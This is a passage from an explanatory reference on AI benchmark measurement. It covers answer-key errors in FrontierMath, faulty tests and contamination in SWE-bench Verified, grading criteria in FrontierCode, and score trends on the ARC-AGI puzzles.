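At launch, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems were wrong, and it planned more expert review and larger rewards for people who reported errors. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious figure for the error rate, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

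In January 2026, Epoch AI found a Tier 4 problem on which its grading program had rejected correct answers from five OpenAI models or settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also describes a misstated sample problem, for which several models had correctly answered the question as written rather than the one its author intended.

OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, as henry reports, and Epoch AI began a full audit. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for mistakes, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. In a notice of 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that about a third of the problems had fatal errors. By the time it released the corrected version on 12 June, it had found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12.

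| | Problems | Corrected | Removed | Share faulty | Highest honest score before the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | about 57% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | about 62% |

The last column assumes that a perfect solver loses the point on every faulty problem, so m is 0. The true maximum was probably somewhat higher, because a model could sometimes guess what the author meant. Even so, GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 was within about five points of the maximum score. About four in ten FrontierMath problems were faulty, as in the hypothetical test at the start of this reference.

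So many errors escaped notice partly because the problems were so hard. Few people could check them, and when models fail most questions, a model's disagreement with the answer key is no reason to suspect the key. Disagreement becomes informative only when models are usually right, so an audit that starts with AI screening improves as the models do. It is still likely to miss problems on which the models make the same mistake as the problem's author.

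The errors also undermined a careful attempt to measure what 2025 models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and counted the problems the model solved at least once.

| Number of runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, so GPT-5 seemed unlikely to pass 50% however many times it was run. Pooling every run of every model raised the total to 57%, or 165 of 290 problems. Epoch AI estimated that more runs would not raise the total past 70%, and attributed 10 of the remaining 30 points to errors and the other 20 to problems beyond the models' ability.

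The audit removed the basis for that split. Models had by then solved 57% of the problems. If the other 43% matched the share that were faulty, errors could account for the whole remainder, leaving no room to measure a capability ceiling. The match is partly luck, since some solved problems were probably faulty and some sound ones unsolved. Repeated runs show where a model's score levels off, but the cause may be the model or the answer key.

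### From 5% to 97.6%

In the first fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6%. Epoch AI's newsletters reported early scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*), 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). After the audit, scores were higher across the board, but the ranking of models changed little, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

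| Model | Version of the test | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the original test, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives its score on the corrected test as about 75%. About 40 of the 93 points that the top score gained therefore came between two tests of the same model.

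The corrections cannot explain all 40 points. GPT-5.5's original score of 35.4% meant it had solved 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 41 private ones. Even if the original 17 included none of the corrected or removed problems, and GPT-5.5 then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have reached only 29 of 41, or 71%. The rest must come from chance or from different test conditions. Epoch AI ran the corrected test at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 had already risen from 25% to 29% when Epoch AI let it write ten times as much. As with the polyurethane suits, a change in test conditions appeared in the records as a sudden improvement.

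GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, corresponds to solving 40 of 41 problems. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. henry quotes the problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, as saying that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, because AI models had collectively solved every problem at least once. A better model can now solve only one more problem on the test than Astra did.

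### Leaked problems

High scores could also come from contamination, and critics had a specific reason to worry about FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for the test and had access to much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the test in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3. Epoch described OpenAI's access to the data even later.

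OpenAI has 28 of the original 48 private FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI has not shared the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the problems or their answers in training, they should score higher on the 28 than on the other 20.

| Model | Solved of the 28 that OpenAI had | Solved of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
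| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher where OpenAI had the solutions (52% to 42%), but Epoch AI found neither of that model's differences statistically significant. The check on Tiers 1–3 is also weaker, because OpenAI had the text of all 290 problems and all but 53 of the solutions.

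These comparisons are limited because the two groups contain different problems. If the 20 held-out problems were easier or had fewer faulty answer keys, that could hide a benefit from leaks. The results for GPT-5.2 Pro suggest such a difference, because a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the groups were equally hard.

Claude Fable 5 is a better check because OpenAI has exclusive access to the problems, so Anthropic did not have them. Claude Fable 5 still scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5.

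Researchers can also rewrite the questions. In 2024 a team at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Several families of models did noticeably worse on them than on the originals, while the leading models did about equally well on both. The FrontierMath audit had a similar effect by accident. A model that had memorised an old official answer would lose the point once Epoch AI corrected it, yet scores rose.

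None of these checks rules out developers training models narrowly on the kind of question a test uses. FrontierMath rewards a correct final answer, which a model can sometimes find without a proof. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor of problems wrote that the problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess. That contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a critical requirement, but another contributor, Daniel Litt, had not fully taken in the requirement. The first contributor was also surprised at how hard it was to translate the scores into mathematical ability in the ordinary sense.

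### Proofs and open problems

Tests that require proofs address that objection. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs, and the systems lost marks for wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten, two more than OpenAI's entry in the previous round. ProofCouncil, a system that academics built around Astra, solved nine, but cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone.

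Astra scored 70% on these proofs, well below its 97.6% on Tier 4. The problems differ, so the gap does not measure how much guessing helped on FrontierMath. But a model that had learned only to guess final answers would have scored close to zero with First Proof's reviewers. The reviewers also judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

Open problems provide even stronger evidence. Nobody knows the answers, so there is no answer key that could contain errors and no solution that could leak into the training data. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released a broad range of new results from an internal model, with versions written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working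 with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. That was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and it was far harder than anything on FrontierMath.

The systems behind these results were internal models, and at least in Alpöge's case a mathematician worked with them, so the results are not scores for the public models in the Tier 4 table. But a single success on a much harder problem is enough to show that the best AI systems kept improving past the highest level the test could measure. The results don't show how fast they improved, because companies publish their successes and seldom say how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study.

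Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test fixes the list of problems in advance. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them. Bloom chose the 68 that seemed most significant and difficult from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that passes a Lean checker. The remaining risk of an answer-key error is that a problem was translated into Lean incorrectly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that AI wrote 18 of the 68 translations and that expert review of them was not yet complete.

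| Test | What earns the point | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | A correct final answer | 40 of 41 |
| First Proof, October 2026 | A proof that expert reviewers accept | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | A computer-checked proof or disproof of an open problem | 2 of 68 |

Astra disproved one Erdős problem for $218 and proved another for $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none, so the new test has the opposite problem from Tier 4 and is too hard to rank them. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4, but both score 0% on the new test.

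A model may also score zero on this test despite having real mathematical ability. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money before it finished translating it into Lean.

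Astra's results also depend on the budget. Epoch AI saw it solve three more of the 68 in further attempts outside the official rules, with more money per attempt and different software around the model. Reaching five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, about eleven times the cost of the official run.

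## SWE-bench Verified: a plateau made by the grader

Wrong answer keys distorted exams such as MMLU and FrontierMath. Programming tests can also misgrade answers, even though a computer runs the code, because people write the checks and a check can fail code that works. This happened often enough in SWE-bench Verified, a test that AI companies used widely from 2024, to hold down the top scores.

### A bug report and its hidden tests

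Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. They built its 2,294 tasks from resolved issues, mostly bug reports, in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, and kept with each issue the change that the project's developers had accepted as the fix. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 tasks from the web framework Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy, together more than half.

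A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and it edits the files without seeing the tests. The grading program then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the official fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the bug is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so these check whether the model has broken something else. The model gets credit for the issue only if every test passes.

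Developers usually write such tests for their own fix, so the tests may reject other valid fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the software ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to add a warning in exactly the words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

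OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task with even one rating of 2 or 3, along with tasks that had other serious problems. These steps removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, which suggests that the filtering removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

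### The slowdown

The leading score rose from about 33% in August 2024 to 74.9% a year later, a gain of 3.5 points a month. Over the next six months it gained only about one point a month, reaching 80.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%. The top models were clustered about 19 points below the maximum, which matches the definition of stagnation.

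Some slowing is normal as a percentage approaches 100, but that explains only part of this slowdown, because the monthly gain also fell in logits, from 0.15 to 0.06. A forecaster with only these scores could reasonably have concluded that AI was getting better at programming less than half as fast as before.

### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an investigation of the slowdown. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve as written.

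| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for things the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is an example of the narrow kind. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. A SymPy task is an example of the wide kind. The official fix dealt with three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

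The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those o3 tended to fail. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If nobody can pass the 82 honestly and the other 418 are sound, the highest honest score is 83.6%. The top score at the time of the audit was less than three points below that.

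Dividing the scores by 0.836 before taking logits, as in world A of the opening example, removes the slowdown almost completely.

| Date | Leading score | Logit, if the maximum is 100% | Logit, if the maximum is 83.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | −0.70 | −0.42 |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | 1.09 | 2.15 |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | 1.44 | 3.40 |

The last column rises by 0.21 logits a month in both periods. Steady improvement under a measurement ceiling would look like this, but the result depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 90%, the monthly gain still falls by almost half, from 0.18 to 0.10. The calculation also assumes that models never pass a faulty task, but OpenAI had found that they sometimes do.

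### Fixes the models had already seen

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which was not in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI developers train their models on public code, so a model may have been trained on both the problem and its solution.

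To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's ID, and included the right line numbers. GPT-5 could see the official solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another AI judge to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so the results are good evidence that contamination existed but not of how many points it added to scores.

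### Two errors in opposite directions

Overly strict tests lower the highest score that an honest model can reach. Contamination raises the score that a model actually gets, and it helps most on the strictest tasks, where knowing the official fix may be the only way to pass. Let e be the share of tasks that only the official fix can pass, a the share of the sound tasks that a model can solve by skill, and c the share of all tasks whose fix it remembers. If its memory is equally good for easy and hard tasks, its score is

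(1 − e)·(a + c·(1 − a)) + e·c

The benchmark and models in this table are invented. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and 100 of them have tests that only the official fix can pass.

| Model | Sound tasks solved by skill | Sound tasks added by memory | Strict tasks passed by memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: skill 95%, no memory | 380 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| B: skill 75%, remembers 40% | 300 | 40 | 40 | 76% |
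| C: skill 95%, remembers 40% | 380 | 8 | 40 | 85.6% |
| D: skill 100%, no memory | 400 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Models A and B get the same score, but on a new test with sound grading and equally hard tasks, A would score 95% and B 75%. Model D has perfect skill but scores lower than C. B's score is within one point of its true skill because the two errors nearly cancel by chance, which may not be true of other models. A company that improved its training and removed the benchmark's solutions from its data could go from B to A, gaining 20 points in skill with no change in its published score.

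A plateau at 81% does not by itself show whether strong models lost points to bad tests or weaker models made up for those losses from memory.

### What the 2024 check missed

All 82 faulty tasks had passed three human reviewers in 2024. The reviewers had time to get to know the code they were checking but were not always experts in it. It is also hard to see that a test is too narrow, because the reviewer has to think of a correct solution that differs from the official one. By 2026, OpenAI could look at solutions from strong models, including correct fixes that the tests had rejected. As with FrontierMath, the graders' mistakes became easier to find as the models improved.

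The 2024 reviewers judged whether tasks were fair, but a fair task can still be in a model's training data. OpenAI warned at the time that contamination was likely.

Neither check was good at finding tests that are too lenient. A lenient test accepts wrong code and makes a task look solved, but the 2026 audit concentrated on tasks that o3 often failed. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which high-scoring models often wrote changes that a project's maintainers would not have accepted. This is another reason a score on SWE-bench Verified can overstate a model's ability.

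### Past the supposed ceiling

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, ten points above the highest honest score implied by the audit. That score means it failed about 30 tasks. Even if all of its failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible, it passed at least 51 of those 82.

A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had devised a way to convert Verified scores into the length of task a model can complete, but never published it. The benchmark had seemed to saturate "well below 100%", and without a known ceiling the results "could really be anything". The commenter had not been sure a score of 93.9% was possible.

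Memorisation could explain the improvement, so Anthropic tested for it. An AI auditor compared each model's changes with the official fixes and estimated the probability that the model was reciting them. A simpler program looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which either check had flagged any of the models. At its main setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on the full Verified set was 13.1 points. Mythos Preview also did better on private tests that could not have been in its training data, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

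This is the best defence of the benchmark, and it is a good argument about the gap between two models but a weaker one about the level of either score. A model that remembers only the name of a parameter copies very little text, so a check for copied code could easily miss it. Anthropic also saw signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks. Other explanations are that newer models have become better at guessing what a project's developers would want, or that OpenAI's reviewers were too quick to call some tasks impossible. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

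### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI whose tasks require larger changes, often across several files.

| Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 57.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 80.3% |

The Fable 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in June 2026. Anthropic's best score on Pro rose by 27 points in about four months, just after the plateau on Verified had made progress look slower. This rules out a capability ceiling at the level of early 2026.

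Verified also showed an improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with a gain of 1.3 logits compared with 1.1 on Pro. OpenAI's statement that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvement therefore looks too strong, unless memorisation inflated both scores. That is possible, since Pro also uses public code. OpenAI found some contamination in Pro, though less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix from Pro. Anthropic also found signs of memorisation in Pro. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on Pro but only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and lists memorisation as a concern.

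### FrontierCode and the problem of taste

Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent called Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They graded a solution on whether they would accept it into their project, so it has to work, be tidy and well tested, and be limited to what the task needs. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero.

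At first, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Fable 5 then reached 29.3%. By October the leading models' scores on version 1.1 were close together again, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version with larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
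| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third to sixth among the eight models compared. It may have learned habits that suited the older test, or the older test may have been too easy to show how far behind it was. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) supports the second explanation. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, another programming test, SWE-2 scored 92.8%, the highest of seven models. On the much harder version 4, it scored 27.3%, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%.

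Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on version 2.0, but not all of the remaining 54.5 points are room for improvement, because the new graders can also make mistakes.

One of Cognition's example tasks asks for a new function that prints warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function could split the message. An engineer might well agree with the maintainer, but the test rejects working code for a reason the task did not state, much as narrow tests did in SWE-bench Verified.

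Version 2.0 goes further in this direction by adding criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the description does not mention. OpenAI's auditors counted similar requirements as a fault when they found them in wide tests. Cognition argues that a good engineer could infer these requirements from the instructions and the code, which is not true of a hidden function name. The distinction is sensible, but somebody has to decide in each case what a good engineer would infer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such criteria is inherently subjective.

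FrontierCode includes a check that the 2024 review of SWE-bench lacked. Each task's author has to write a valid solution that differs from the official one, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. The author also tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. According to Cognition's own analysis, FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, but the announcement applies that figure to all errors in one place and only to wrong solutions that pass in another. AI models do some of the grading by reviewing the code or adapting the tests to fit it, and they can also make mistakes.

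Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Cognition also competes with some of the companies whose models it ranks. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info".

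## ARC-AGI: five years of low scores, then a jump

Scores on SWE-bench Verified flattened near 81%, largely because its tests rejected working code. Scores were much lower on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, released in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The best score on it took four years to rise from 20% to 33%.

Each puzzle usually has about three example pairs of coloured grids. In every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in closed shapes or extending a pattern. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result exactly. The puzzles need no language and no knowledge beyond basics that children pick up early, such as objects and counting. Each has its own rule, so seeing old puzzles doesn't reveal the answers to new ones.

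Chollet explained the purpose in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at a known task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough training data or by building in the solution. Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The paper measures how hard it is to generalise from a task's training examples by

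GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that solves the task, and T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. GD ranges from 0, when T already handles new cases, to nearly 1, when T is no help. A second version of the formula also includes the system's starting state, so anything its developers taught it beforehand lowers the difficulty. Nobody can compute H in general, so the puzzles are a practical substitute, with rules that developers should not be able to prepare for.

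### Stagnation far below the maximum

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every one. A score close to 100% was therefore possible, so a measurement ceiling cannot explain why the best system scored only 33%. Either the systems could not do the task or nobody was running them in the right way.

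| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, answering directly | 0% |
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | 20% |
| End of 2023 | Best competition entry | 33% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, answering directly | 5% |

The competition entries were tested on private puzzles, GPT-4o on a "semi-private" set that may be shown to commercial models, and GPT-3 on public puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little. The 2020 winner used no language model and searched by brute force through combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. Over the same four years, developers greatly increased the computing power used to train language models, and those models passed many exams, but they still scored lower on ARC-AGI-1 than the 2020 program when answering directly.

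Chollet and colleagues interpreted this as a failure of the whole approach. Larger models memorised more, but in their view the generality of the best systems had been "roughly static" from 2020 to early 2024, and progress towards general intelligence had stalled. They thought a model that only retrieves and blends patterns from its training data could not handle a new rule.

Claims that AI progress was slowing spread in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described disappointing internal results at Google and Anthropic as well. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that gains had plateaued from scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who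 had argued since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the reports as confirmation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall".

Most of the evidence was anonymous employees' accounts of unpublished results, which outsiders could not check. The claims also differed in scope. Sutskever's was about one way of improving models, and the same Reuters article described companies turning to another, in which a model uses more computing to reason before it answers. Marcus's claim was about deep learning in general.

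### What o3 scored, and what it cost

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, announced results for OpenAI's new model o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. It had tested the model at two computing budgets.

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
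| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are estimates that ARC Prize later revised to match OpenAI's published prices. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. Entries to the 2024 competition, which had to run on one graphics processor, could use about $10 of computing for all 100 puzzles.

The jump had at least three causes: more computing, training on similar puzzles and a new technique. The effect of computing is the easiest to measure, because the two runs used the same model. Using about 170 times as much computing added 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. This gain is small, but the smaller budget was already large, at about 56,000 tokens (word fragments) per sample, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models reason for longer.

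OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, about 300 in all. Those puzzles are meant to teach the format, and competitors had trained on them too, some adding hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so its effect was unknown. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. Because it was a different model and ran on a smaller budget, the 23-point drop doesn't show how much the puzzle training helped.

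OpenAI's technique was to train o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so it could propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains, with a second model judging them. Even the released o3 scored 53%, about ten times what GPT-4o had scored by answering directly. But reasoning also costs money, so the effects of technique and budget can't be fully separated.

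ARC Prize wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The evidence is consistent with this claim if it refers to training bigger models, but the claim is too strong if it refers to computing in general. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had already reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write thousands of small programs per puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples.

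### Signs before December 2024

A forecaster who extrapolated from the record scores would have missed the jump. The rise from 20% to 33% averaged 0.17 logits a year. At that rate, the best score would have reached 85%, the target for the competition's grand prize, in about 2038.

Several results from 2024 pointed the other way, including Greenblatt's in the middle of the year. Other researchers used test-time training, which adjusts a model's internal settings on each puzzle's examples before it answers. According to Chollet and colleagues, models that predicted the output grid directly scored at most 11% without this step, but the best with it scored 55.5% by November. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) reported 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles. In September, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18% with a single attempt per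 puzzle, compared with 5% for GPT-4o.

Greenblatt's search added 2.7 logits to GPT-4o's score, and o1-preview scored 1.4 logits above GPT-4o. Adding the two gains gives a rough forecast of 76% for a reasoning model with a large budget. o3 scored almost exactly that on its smaller budget, but the agreement is partly luck. With only 100 puzzles, sampling error alone makes the forecast uncertain by about ten points either way, and o3 did not use Greenblatt's method. The forecast also gives no date, but it shows that by mid-September 2024 a score far above the record was plausible.

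Chollet and colleagues came close to this conclusion themselves. They estimated that a search like Greenblatt's could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They also expected every leading AI system to adopt such search techniques within 12 to 24 months. Their report still describes the test as unbeaten, so the estimate seems to predate o3.

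The winner of the 2020 competition solved only 20% of the private set, but all the entries combined would have solved 49%. Brute force could therefore already solve nearly half the puzzles. The record scores understated what existing methods could do together, and the puzzles tested adaptation to new rules less purely than their design suggested.

### ARC-AGI-2: the same format, a shorter plateau

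ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, in March 2025. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that leading language models, including the released o3, at first scored no more than a few percent on it. Much of o3's success on the older puzzles therefore did not carry over.

This plateau lasted months instead of years. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle, and that a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results page.

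The o3 result depended on a huge budget, but scores later rose among competitors with small budgets too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest's winning entry scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using a compressed open-weight model on four modest processors with no internet access. Several of its agents wrote and tested programs, and another revised their answers.

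But the same contest showed that a good score need not mean general intelligence. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, close to what Opus 4.5, a far larger general-purpose model, had scored a year earlier. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that AI companies had begun tuning their systems for ARC's particular logic, a practice that private puzzles do not prevent.

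Scores on ARC-AGI-1 were low for years but are now saturated. Between June and November 2026, ten releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored exactly 98.5%. The likely reason for the identical scores is that one or two puzzles are ambiguous or wrongly marked, though the models could also share a weakness. Finding out would require examining the puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

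ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple games. A player sees a grid and the possible moves but isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to discover both by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number a typical person needed on a first try. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

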